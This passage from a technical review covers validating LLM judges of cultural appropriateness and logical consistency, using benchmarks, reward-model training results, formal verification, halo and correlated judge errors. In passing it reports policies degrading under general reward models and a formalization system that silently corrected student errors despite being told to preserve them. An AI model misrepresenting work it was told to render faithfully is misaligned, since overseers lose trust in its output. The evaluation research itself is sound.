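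Most of the gain probably comes from the training data. RM-R1, a rival method of the same size, scored 54.6 percent as published and 75.5 percent after the researchers retrained it on their own data. That leaves about three points of the gain for the method itself.

### Polite advice that breaks the norm

Politeness is an especially difficult surface feature for a culture judge because polite wording is part of good manners. Yuan and colleagues tested whether reward models can judge an answer's cultural appropriateness regardless of how polite its wording is. For 100 scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three answers of similar style, fluency and length. The appropriate answer recommends the act that the norm requires. The generic answer sounds sensible but omits that act, and the opposite answer recommends the wrong act for a plausible reason. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated the answers in a separate step,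 and the researchers kept the 71 scenarios whose ratings followed the intended order.

In the farewell example, Y is an appropriate answer, Z is a generic one and X is an opposite one. General reward models could do well at preferring appropriate answers to generic ones, but they were much less reliable when comparing appropriate answers with opposite ones. In the gift case, they favoured the polite advice to wait. One possible explanation is that these models reward any definite recommendation, regardless of what it recommends, and X makes one while Z doesn't.

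The researchers also trained a specialised reward model, CRISP-RM, and used it and seven general models to select among answers. Scores range from 1 to 5 on NormCompass, the researchers' own test, and from −100 to 100 on CultureForest.

| Method of selection | NormCompass, best of 8 | NormCompass, best of 16 | CultureForest, best of 8 | CultureForest, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 3.60 | 3.60 | 56.93 | 56.93 |
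| CRISP-RM (4B) | 3.89 | 3.92 | 59.54 | 60.23 |
| INF-ORM (70B, general) | 3.82 | 3.83 | 55.95 | 55.44 |
| QRM (27B, general) | 3.79 | 3.80 | 56.68 | 56.23 |
| Skywork V2 (4B, general) | 3.70 | 3.71 | 56.01 | 55.37 |

On CultureForest, all seven general models did slightly worse than a random pick, and each did worse with 16 answers to choose from than with 8. The differences are small, but a sound score should lead to better selections when there are more answers to choose from.

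Training made the disagreement between the two tests much larger. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, the small model that collapsed on CultureForest (see the first section).

| Reward used in training | NormCompass | CultureForest | CultureForest, valid outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.27 | 56.18 | 56.72 |
| Skywork V2 (general) | 3.52 | 23.96 | 24.29 |
| CuSiR (culture, social fit and politeness) | 3.08 | 24.52 | 25.30 |
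| CRISP-RM | 3.69 | 57.60 | 58.13 |

The last column excludes answers that the software can't read. Both tests score these as zero, and training can damage a model's output format, so formatting errors alone could lower a score. Without these answers, the score under the general reward model still fell from 56.72 to 24.29, so bad formatting explains almost none of the drop. It explains more of the apparent success on NormCompass. The original model scored 3.37 there among valid outputs, which reduces the gain from about 0.25 points to 0.15.

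CuSiR is the closest of these rewards to a combined score. In Yuan and colleagues' version, a small Llama model scored each answer for cultural fit, social fit and politeness, and the training reward combined the three scores. Although the model was given the correct norm when scoring cultural fit, the policy trained on this reward scored almost as low on CultureForest as the one trained on the general reward.

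The scoring rule of *CultureForest* helps to interpret the size of these drops. A separate model, the verifier, checks each answer against three norms and gives a verdict of satisfied, violated or neutral on each. Satisfying every norm scores 100, violating every norm scores −100, and staying neutral throughout scores −50. If a policy never violated a norm, a fall from 56 to 24 would mean that the weighted share of norms it satisfied fell from about 71 to 49 percent. If it was never neutral, the share would have fallen from 78 to 62 percent. The total doesn't distinguish a drift towards vague answers like Z from a drift towards wrong ones like X, so a developer should report the three verdicts separately.

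CultureForest is also the more independent test of CRISP-RM. GPT-5.6 Sol scored both the answers CRISP-RM learned from and the answers on NormCompass, so CRISP-RM's gains on NormCompass may partly reflect that model's preferences. The general reward models learned from other data, so this problem doesn't affect them. CultureForest's verifier is a different model, trained partly on labels from people. On CultureForest, training with CRISP-RM raised Qwen3-4B's score by 1.4 points and the larger Qwen3-8B's by 0.01, though a weaker third model gained 11.9. For the two Qwen models, this test shows that CRISP-RM avoided the collapse, but it offers little evidence of improvement.

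This independence is limited because NormCompass, *CultureForest* and CARB all draw on the Cultural Atlas, a website with expert-checked accounts of customs in many countries. NormCompass takes its norms from the NormAd dataset, which drew its etiquette descriptions from the Atlas, as Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *ExCAM*. *CultureForest* takes its norms from the Atlas, and CARB uses it for some of its questions. If the Atlas were wrong about gifts in German offices, all three benchmarks could repeat the mistake and appear to confirm each other.

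As a check, two human annotators scored 100 answers. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.73 against 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the annotators, like the model, were given the norm, so the agreement shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can apply a stated norm, not whether the people concerned hold it.

### Errors that local readers notice

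*JuICE* relies on what local readers notice instead of a list of norms. It covers stories, creative ideas and practical advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two LLM judges independently marked cultural and language errors in each of 1,050 long answers. An error stayed in the set only if every person who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors.

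Some of these errors are plain mistakes of fact or grammar, but others involve no false statement. In one story, the scent of jasmine makes an Indonesian city street pleasant, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Checking claims against reference works misses much of this. When the researchers used Wikipedia as the evidence, the results matched the human annotations with an F1 of only 0.20.

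F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged passages that are real errors, with recall R, the share of real errors that the judge flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.55, which gives an F1 of 0.51. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.50. The precision figures are probably a little too low, because the annotators didn't try to find every error and some flagged passages may be real errors that nobody marked. Recall may be too high for some models, because earlier Gemini and GPT models helped find the errors. No judge caught more than 48 percent of the errors that people had found.

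The six best judges caught 38 to 69 percent of factual inaccuracies about a culture, but only 19 to 31 percent of cases where an answer left out cultural context it needed. In a simpler task, judges only had to decide whether a given sentence contained an error. Because most sentences contain no error, Claude Opus 4.7 could classify 85 percent of all sentences correctly while catching only 24 percent of the faulty ones.

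Adding definitions and examples of the subtler errors to the prompt raised Gemma 4 31B's recall from 0.34 to 0.39 but lowered its precision from 0.60 to 0.52, and F1 rose by only 0.01. Giving it examples of plain errors alone lowered its recall on four of the five subtler types. Filling a culture rubric with easy examples may therefore make the judge worse at hard cases.

*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, a submission to a 2025 conference, had already described this weakness. It reported that models' skill at judging English answers carried over well to Korean ones, but that the same models failed to penalise answers to which people had added cultural misrepresentations. Judges newer than those in *JuICE* may do better, though good results in a language are not evidence that a judge can recognise cultural errors.

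Leiter and colleagues trained a judge, ExCAM, specifically to find cultural errors. It quotes each error, rates it as minor or major, and explains it. The score is the sum of the deductions, 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. This judge is easier to validate than one that returns only a number such as 0.6, because a local reader can check whether each stated error is real.

On a test set with equal numbers of sound and faulty examples, ExCAM classified about 80 percent of examples correctly, more than 10 percent better than GPT-5. To see whether this carries over to new material, the researchers left each of its nine source datasets out of training in turn and tested ExCAM on the omitted one. It did significantly better than its untrained base model on six of them, but was no better than chance on irony.

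These results aren't comparable with those from *JuICE*. Most of ExCAM's faulty examples are wrong options from existing quizzes, and a language model wrote the rest, so they may be easier to spot than the errors that models make by accident. ExCAM's training also favours majority opinion. In one example, the most common Malaysian answer to a survey question was "Not too well", and ExCAM treats "Not well at all" as a cultural error, even if a Malaysian respondent chose it.

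### What a validation set needs

A usable validation set needs a written statement of the reference group, the situation and the date, since customs change. The panel should come from that group and vary in age and education. *JuICE* drew its annotators largely from university communities, and the researchers expect this to favour the errors that younger, more educated people notice. Panel members should say what they would accept before seeing a reference norm, and the developer should keep every vote.

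Each question needs appropriate, generic and opposite answers that match in tone and length, because a judge can pass the easier comparison and fail the harder one. The test set should also include ordinary model answers in which local readers have marked the errors, including omissions. The norms it tests must not appear in the judge's training data. If the judge learned about German farewell gifts in training, a new story about a German farewell gift doesn't test much. The model that labelled the training data shouldn't supply the gold measure either.

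A test set needs enough questions from each culture to measure the judge's accuracy on that culture. NormCompass has 222 questions covering 19 cultures, which would be about 12 per culture if they were spread evenly. For a judge that is right 80 percent of the time, the 95 percent margin of error on its measured accuracy is about 23 percentage points either way with 12 questions, and about 6 with 200.

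An entry in such a set for the farewell gift might look like this. The panel has 20 members, and all the figures are invented.

| Answer | Type | Panel members who accept the advice | Share | Culture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Appropriate | 17 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| X | Opposite | 5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Y | Appropriate | 17 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Z | Generic | 8 | 0.40 | 0.6 |

The judge ranks the three types in the right order, but it overrates Z by 0.2, much more than it overrates any other answer. If the same happened across many questions, selecting answers by this score would favour vague advice whenever the appropriate answers scored a little low. W and Y recommend the same act and the panel supports them equally, so the 0.1 gap between their scores is either noise or the judge's response to something other than the advice.

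## Testing a logical-consistency score

People use "logical consistency" for several different properties, and a judge that measures one of them well may miss the others. This makes a logic judge harder to validate than it might seem, even though contradictions don't vary by country and validation doesn't require choosing a reference group or looking up customs, as it does for a culture judge.

### Four meanings of the name

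- Internal consistency: the claims in an answer can all be true together. An answer that advises opening the gift now and also taking it home unopened fails this test.
- Valid steps: each conclusion follows from the reasons for it.
- Stable verdicts: a model's answers still fit together when someone rewords or negates the question. If it says yes to "Should I open it now?", it should say no to "Should I keep it wrapped until I get home?"
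- Factual accuracy: the claims agree with known facts.

Factual accuracy often goes by a name similar to logical consistency, though it isn't a form of consistency. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, include "factuality consistency" in their survey of logical consistency, although they note that the two differ. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people and models rate answers for "logical correctness", which they defined as whether an answer is factually accurate and addresses the question. They found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers more on this property than on most others, but given that definition, the finding is mainly about factual accuracy.

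A logically consistent answer can be false. For example, an answer might say, "German colleagues expect a gift to stay wrapped until the party is over. This is a German office. So your colleagues expect you to leave the gift wrapped." These statements don't contradict each other, and the conclusion follows from the premises. But if the custom is to open gifts on the spot, the first premise and the advice are both wrong.

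A vague answer is consistent for a different reason: it claims very little. Deleting claims from a consistent answer never makes it inconsistent, because if all the claims can be true together, so can any selection of them. Similarly, an answer without arguments contains no invalid ones. Answer Z ("Customs vary, so do what feels comfortable") therefore gets full marks, as would a blank reply.

A single answer can't show whether a model's verdicts are stable. Cheng and colleagues give the example of Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one, though each reply looks fine alone. A score for one answer can cover only internal consistency and the validity of its steps, so stable verdicts need a separate test.

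### A language model with a rubric

The most common way to produce the score is to give a language model written criteria. The first section described the two ends of the scale in the logic rubric of Sprejer and colleagues. The full scale is:

| Score | What the answer is like |
|---|---|
| 0.0–0.9 | Direct contradictions, circular reasoning or conclusions without support |
| 1.0–1.9 | Contradictions that emerge on closer analysis, or crucial steps missing |
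| 2.0–2.9 | Small gaps, unstated assumptions, incomplete arguments |
| 3.0–3.9 | Generally valid arguments with minor imperfections |
| 4.0 | A complete, explicit argument with every step justified |

This method works on any text, and the judge can follow hedges, implications and everyday phrasing that more rigid tools can't handle. But the scale combines internal consistency and the validity of steps in one number, so a score of 1.5 may mean that two claims conflict or that a step is missing, and readers can't tell which from the score.

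The rubric also includes "soundness". In logic, an argument is sound if its steps are valid and its premises are true, so this criterion reintroduces factual accuracy. The reasoning in Answer X is valid but rests on a doubtful premise about embarrassing the givers. A judge that checks only validity could give it 4.0, while one that also checks the premise could give it far less, and both would be following the rubric. A developer who wants a pure logic score should remove "soundness" from the rubric and tell the judge to take the premises as given.

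The rubric also has no rule for answers that make no argument. Z has no flaws that would put it in a low band, but it lacks the complete argument needed for a 4.0, so the judge has to improvise a score.

Contradictions are also hard to detect. *ContraDoc* is a dataset of human-annotated documents, some of which contain one sentence that contradicts the rest. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o flagged 79 percent of the contradictory documents in this dataset, but also 30 percent of the sound ones. If one answer in ten contained a contradiction, fewer than a quarter of the flags from a judge with these error rates would be correct. Newer models probably do better, but a developer should still measure the false alarm rate.

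### Judges that fill in missing premises

A judge may also supply a missing reason itself and then approve the argument. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this for proofs that language models wrote for 900 logic problems. The researchers generated each problem from formulas, turned them into a story and asked models to prove a conclusion from the stated facts and rules.

One proof concluded "Controlled" from the facts "Operational" and "Dispensers". The conclusion depends on a rule that the problem included but the proof did not cite. Prover9, a program that searches for formal proofs, rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues think that judges favour what sounds plausible over what strictly follows, and that they fill in missing rules from the context or their own expectations.

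The researchers compared the methods with human annotators to measure how often the methods made errors. The model judges could see reference solutions. In the alternative method, a language model only translated each step into formulas, and Prover9 decided whether the step was valid.

| Method | Disagreement with people on steps | Disagreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 22.8% | 28.5% |
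| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, with reasoning | 12.8% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as translator, with Prover9 | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with Prover9 | 1.2% | 4.8% |

The same DeepSeek model made about 19 times as many errors when it judged steps as when it only translated them. These rates count both kinds of error that judges made, accepting bad steps and rejecting good ones. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected a valid step because the step combined several operations.

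The comparison also overstates how well the verifier would do on ordinary advice, which doesn't come with matching formulas. The stories came from formulas, and the translator received examples that matched sentences with formulas. The four annotators were also co-authors of the paper.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested for gap-filling more directly by deleting a required step from worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Four judges then assessed whether the answer followed, and they passed 78 to 99 percent of the damaged solutions. One judge passed almost everything, so its result is weak evidence about missing steps. The largest judge's results are more informative because it flagged 29 percent of solutions with an invented fact, but only 5 percent of those with a deleted step and 2 percent of the intact ones. Unlike an invented fact, a missing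 step isn't on the page, so a judge has to work out what should be there to detect the gap. All four judges were small, with at most 26 billion parameters.

Madiraju points out that passing such a solution can be defensible if a reader can infer the missing step from the rest. People leave out obvious premises all the time. Answer Y, for example, omits the premise that one should do what the givers want, and a judge that rejected it for this would be useless for everyday advice. But if an answer said only "It's a farewell, so wait until you get home", a generous judge would have to supply a claim about German customs, possibly a false one. The developer should therefore write down which premises the judge may supply. A reasonable rule is to allow only those that nobody in the reference group would dispute.

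### A classifier of entailment and contradiction

A second method uses a small model trained for natural language inference. Given two texts, it estimates the probability that the first implies the second (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *D-SMART*, used such a classifier because they thought that GPT-4's overall quality scores could miss contradictions in well-written replies. They compared each turn of a conversation with the conversation so far and calculated

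CS = ((P_E − P_C) + 1) / 2,

where P_E is the probability of entailment and P_C the probability of contradiction. The result is near 1 for a statement that follows from what came before and near 0 for one that conflicts with it. With invented probabilities of 0.05 for entailment and 0.80 for contradiction, the score is 0.125.

A statement that only adds new information scores about 0.5, because the probabilities of entailment and contradiction are both low. A statement also scores about 0.5 when the classifier splits its probability evenly between the two. Repeating an earlier sentence scores close to 1, so the formula scores repetition higher than new information. Lei and colleagues also reported the share of turns that the classifier labelled as entailed. GPT-4o with their memory system reached 38.5 percent, the highest of the GPT-4o systems they compared. This low figure needn't indicate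 poor logic, since a useful reply usually adds something that doesn't follow from the conversation.

The classifier is fast and gives the same output for the same input. To use it on a single answer, a developer could compare the sentences in pairs, but this misses conflicts that only appear when three sentences are taken together. "A magpie is a bird", "Birds have wings" and "Magpies have no wings" can't all be true, yet no two of them conflict.

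Pairwise comparison also penalises length, which would again favour short, vague replies. An answer with n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three sentences and 66 for twelve. If the classifier wrongly reported a contradiction in 1 percent of pairs, independently for each pair, it would flag about 3 percent of consistent three-sentence answers and 48 percent of consistent twelve-sentence answers.

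*LegalWiz* (2025), a system that creates legal documents with contradictions for testing, uses an entailment classifier as a first filter and sends suspicious pairs to a larger language model. Filtering is probably the best role for an entailment classifier, because these classifiers can rely on misleading word patterns and struggle with subtle reasoning.

### A formal verifier

The third method translates an argument into logical formulas and uses a program called a solver to check it. The solver tests whether the premises, Φ, can all be true together with ¬q, the negation of the conclusion q. If they can't, the conclusion follows from the premises.

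For Y, let g mean "the givers want to see the gift opened" and o mean "you should open it now". Y's stated argument has the premise g and the conclusion o. Since g and ¬o can both be true, the solver finds no proof. Adding the unstated premise g → o ("if the givers want to see it opened, you should open it now") makes the argument valid, because g, g → o and ¬o can't all be true. X passes in the same way once its premises are explicit. The solver has no information about German offices, so it can't check whether either argument's premises are true there.

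*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to each step while a model is still reasoning. Before translating a step, the system separates it into premises, unstated assumptions and a conclusion. It also checks that the premises don't contradict each other, because anything can be proved from contradictory premises. A language model still judges whether the unstated assumptions are acceptable, so the method still involves gap-filling, but the assumptions are written down and a person can inspect them.

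A correct step can fail verification if the solver can't decide it or if the translation breaks the solver's syntax rules. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial reasoning problems, GPT-5-nano answered every question correctly, yet 11 percent of its steps failed verification. On FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning in English, Gemini 2.5 answered 79 percent of questions correctly, but 76 percent of its steps were unverified. Hu and colleagues give undecided steps partial credit for this reason.

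Everyday advice is even harder to verify because it depends on words such as "usually" and "probably". The statement "Germans usually open gifts at once" does not establish what people in a particular office will do. A formal verifier therefore suits answers with strict rules and definite conclusions, and a developer who applies it to etiquette can expect it to leave many steps undecided.

### Where translation goes wrong

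Some translation errors make a good argument fail. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) notes that a model may translate "like" and "likes" as two different predicates, which the solver then treats as unrelated. A translation can also omit background knowledge. Cheng and colleagues describe a puzzle in which any person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry reads *Walden*. The solver can't derive that Harry gains knowledge unless the translation also states that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

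Errors that make a bad argument pass are more dangerous. *LeanSide* (2026) checks students' mathematical proofs by translating them into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Experts judged the system unfaithful to the student's meaning on 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about eleven times as high. In 12 cases, the system corrected a small student error that kept the translation from compiling, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. High overall accuracy would hide this problem because most steps are correct, and the translation fails more often on the incorrect ones, which the verifier is meant to catch. *FaithformBench* (2026) requires a faithful translation to keep invalid reasoning invalid.

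A small change of order can also turn a substantial claim into a trivial one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, meaning that some point is at least as high as every other. If the translation swaps "some" and "every", the claim becomes that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is always true because each point is as high as itself. The solver proves this version, but that doesn't show whether the original claim is true.

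*Grading the Graders* (2026) stresses that the solver can't detect such errors, because it checks the proof of whatever statement it receives. The translation therefore needs its own check. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 looked for errors such as invented premises and the use of the conclusion as a premise. The researchers reviewed 50 of its verdicts, drawn partly from cases with wrong predictions, and found six in which it had missed a subtle error. Another option is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original, which is the idea behind *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026). This could expose a silent correction, but it can't settle which reading of an ambiguous sentence is right. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that some sentences have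 no single correct formula.

### Rewording and negating the question

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces 350 families of questions to test whether a model's verdicts are stable. Each family has a base question and four reformulations, such as a double negation or a version in the passive voice. The possible answers are "Yes", "No" and "Cannot be determined". A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five versions correctly.

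GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9 percent of the base questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 got all five versions right in only 86.6 percent of families, and GPT-5.4-mini in only 60.3 percent. Some drop is unavoidable because a model has more chances to make a mistake on five questions than on one. If each version had the same accuracy as the base question and errors were independent, about 95 percent of families would still be fully correct. The actual results are lower because some reformulations are much harder. GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 98.7 percent of passive-voice versions but on only 72.4 percent of contrapositives, which turn "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A".

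The hardest category for GPT-5.4 was nested negation, with questions such as "Is it not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals?" Reasoning before answering raised the model's consistency on these families from 50 to 94 percent, but lowered it from 92 to 20 percent on questions about "all" and "some". In that category, the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, and all of these answers were wrong according to the answer key. Overall consistency stayed at 86.6 percent because the gain and the loss cancelled out.

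The size of that loss may depend partly on the questions. In modern logic, "all" does not imply "some", because "all unicorns have horns" counts as true if there are no unicorns. A test that includes such inferences should specify which convention to use. Negated questions are tricky for people too, since "Is it not probable that…?" sounds like it invites agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) avoids this by asking "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?"

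Gu and Chen ran their tests in April 2026, and there seems to be no published rerun on newer models, so the exact rates may no longer hold. They also tested models that answer questions, not judges, but the same test is easy to run on a judge. The developer asks the judge whether the conclusion follows, then whether it fails to follow, and counts how often the two verdicts conflict. A conflict shows, without any human label, that at least one verdict is wrong. Agreement is evidence that the judge is reliable, but not that its verdicts are correct.

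### A test set that includes empty answers

The edit tests described earlier also work here, starting from answers that contain a complete argument. For the farewell gift, a complete version of Y might read, "The givers want to see the gift opened. You should do what the givers want. So open it now." It contains three claims, including the advice to open the gift.

| Type of item | Change | Logic score should | Number of claims should |
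|---|---|---|---|
| Planted contradiction | Add "Keep it wrapped until you get home" | Fall | Rise |
| Deleted premise, hard to guess | Remove the sentence about what the givers want to see | Fall | Fall |
| Deleted premise, easy to guess | Remove "You should do what the givers want" | Follow the written rule on omissions | Fall |
| Harmless rewording | Change "open it now" to "don't wait to open it" | Stay the same | Stay the same |
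| Empty answer | Replace everything with Z | Not count as evidence of good reasoning | Fall to zero |

The planted contradictions should include some that emerge only from three sentences together and some between sentences that are far apart. The harmless rewordings should include compressed but valid arguments, since judges may reject these. Madiraju recommends adding solutions with plain errors, such as wrong arithmetic, to show whether a judge that passes everything can detect any fault. Here too, people should confirm what each change did, and the developer should report the results for each type separately.

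The last column of the table is a second measurement, the number of checkable claims that bear on the question. Researchers who study factual accuracy already need something similar, because an answer with one true sentence contains no errors. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets a number K of supported claims that a reader would want, and gives no extra credit beyond it. For a logic score, the developer can count claims whether or not they are true:

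coverage = min(n / K, 1),

where n is the number of claims that bear on the question. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an answer with no supported claims gets zero on the combined measure of accuracy and coverage, however few errors it contains.

Evaluators still need to count the relevant facts an answer covers, even when the prompt asks for a complete answer. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested such a prompt on explanations of events in motor races. When five models were told to state every fact the data supported, their average coverage of relevant facts fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

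A model can also raise its claim count by padding an answer with trivial claims. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) gives the example of a question about the number of planets. An answer that leaves out "eight planets" loses as many points as one that leaves out "Venus is a planet", although only the first fails to answer the question. The developer should therefore count only claims that help answer the question, and include padded versions of Z in the test set. Two people should independently count the claims in a sample to check that the definition is clear enough.

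For the farewell question, K could be 2, one recommendation and one reason. The counts below are invented, like the scores.

| Answer | Logic score | Relevant claims | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| X | 1.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.7 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Z | 1.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

"Customs vary" is a checkable claim, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do with this gift, so Z scores zero on coverage. Coverage therefore detects a fault in Z that the logic score misses. It doesn't detect the fault in X, which reasons correctly from definite claims but gives the wrong advice.

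## Checking that the two scores measure different things

A culture judge and a logic judge may each pass their own tests and still measure largely the same thing. If both run on the same language model, both may give extra credit for fluent, long or confident writing, and the combined score would then reward those qualities twice. Similarly, answer Z in the running example does well on both scores by committing to nothing.

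### Halo between criteria

Researchers who study human examiners use the term "halo" for an overall impression that influences the marks for separate qualities. Language models can have the same problem. Chehbouni and colleagues note in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that models often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in 12 models that marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so the marks would correlate somewhat even without halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency, then correlated the unexplained parts of the marks. This leftover correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. When six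 of the cheaper models marked each competency in a separate call, the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. A developer should therefore ask for the culture score and the logic score in separate prompts.

Human raters show halo too. On two sets of English essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two trained human raters. But the figures depend heavily on how halo is calculated. The same raters' halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another, so comparing halo figures from different studies makes little sense.

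There is also evidence that models can distinguish between criteria. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, one at a time. They looked for patterns of activity inside the models, called features, that appeared more often for summaries that experts had rated well or badly. Each criterion had its own set of features. Yet the fluency scores agreed with the experts less than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen), while a simple predictor trained on the fluency features reached 0.56 and 0.60. So a judge can distinguish a criterion internally and still report scores for it that don't match expert ratings. The rubric may partly explain the mismatch, since it penalised formatting problems and all the summaries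 were in lower case.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test for whether two scores measure different things. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The table helps the researcher tell whether two scores agree because they measure the same trait or because they come from the same method.

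For the etiquette answers, the traits are culture and logic. One method is a language model used to score both traits, with a rubric for each. In addition, people who know German offices rate the answers for culture, and a formal check of the argument measures logic. All the correlations below are invented, and the numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Culture, model | Logic, model | Culture, native raters | Logic, formal check |
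|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture, model | (0.90) | | | |
| Logic, model | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Culture, native raters | 0.55 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Logic, formal check | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | (0.95) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to workplace assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's main criteria. The reliabilities should be the highest numbers in the table, as they are here. Two measurements of the same trait should agree reasonably well, and the correlations of 0.55 and 0.60 are reasonably high. They should also agree better than measurements that differ in both trait and method, which correlate at only 0.15 to 0.25.

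The matrix fails the remaining criterion, which is that two methods measuring the same trait should agree more closely than two different traits measured by one method. The model's culture and logic scores correlate at 0.70, so the logic score accounts for 49 percent of the variation in the culture score (the square of the correlation). The logic score therefore predicts the model's culture score better than the native raters' culture scores do, since those account for only 30 percent.

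Neither noise nor a real link between good reasoning and cultural appropriateness is enough to explain why the pattern fails. Noise in the ratings and the formal check lowers 0.55 and 0.60. The standard correction, which divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises both to about 0.65. But it also raises 0.70 to 0.78, so the pattern still fails. If well-reasoned answers really tended to be culturally appropriate, the native raters' culture scores should correlate strongly with the formal check of logic. These two measures share neither a model nor a rubric, and they correlate at 0.15. Most of the 0.70 must therefore come from something in the model.

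The failure doesn't make the culture score worthless. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026), a study of pension choices, also tests whether an overlapping measure adds information beyond the others. A partial correlation can do this here. It gives the correlation between x and y after removing what a third measure z predicts of each:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

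The result is 0.54 when x is the model's culture score, y is the native raters' score and z is the model's logic score. The culture score still contains information about customs that the logic score lacks, but it also contains a lot of information that the two scores share.

Correlations also depend on the answers in the sample. If some answers are excellent and others are gibberish, almost any two quality scores will correlate strongly. The culture and logic scores of W, X, Y and Z correlate at −0.87 because these answers were chosen to be better on one property than the other. A test set should contain many such answers, along with ordinary ones, and the developer should report the correlation for each group separately.

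*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the matrix to personality tests of language models. It required a trait's correlation across two questionnaires to exceed its correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. In the invented matrix, 0.55 exceeds the other numbers in its row and column by only 0.17 on average.

### Errors that different models share

Running the two judges on different models may seem an obvious remedy, but different models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The errors of any two models correlated at 0.39 on average. For k judges with an average error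 correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 percent of the pairs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher error correlations among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Changing developer helped much less in Kohli's panel, where the error correlation was about 0.44 within model families and 0.39 between them. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average to 0.46. Kohli deliberately included many pairs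 on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible minority readings. But even on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones.

Newer judges show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no text, on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks. On all seven sets of graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies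 also made these errors.

The model judges and the human raters read different instructions, so some of the errors the judges shared may reflect rating conventions missing from the judges' instructions. A developer could have the same problem, because an incomplete culture rubric would lead every model to make the same errors.

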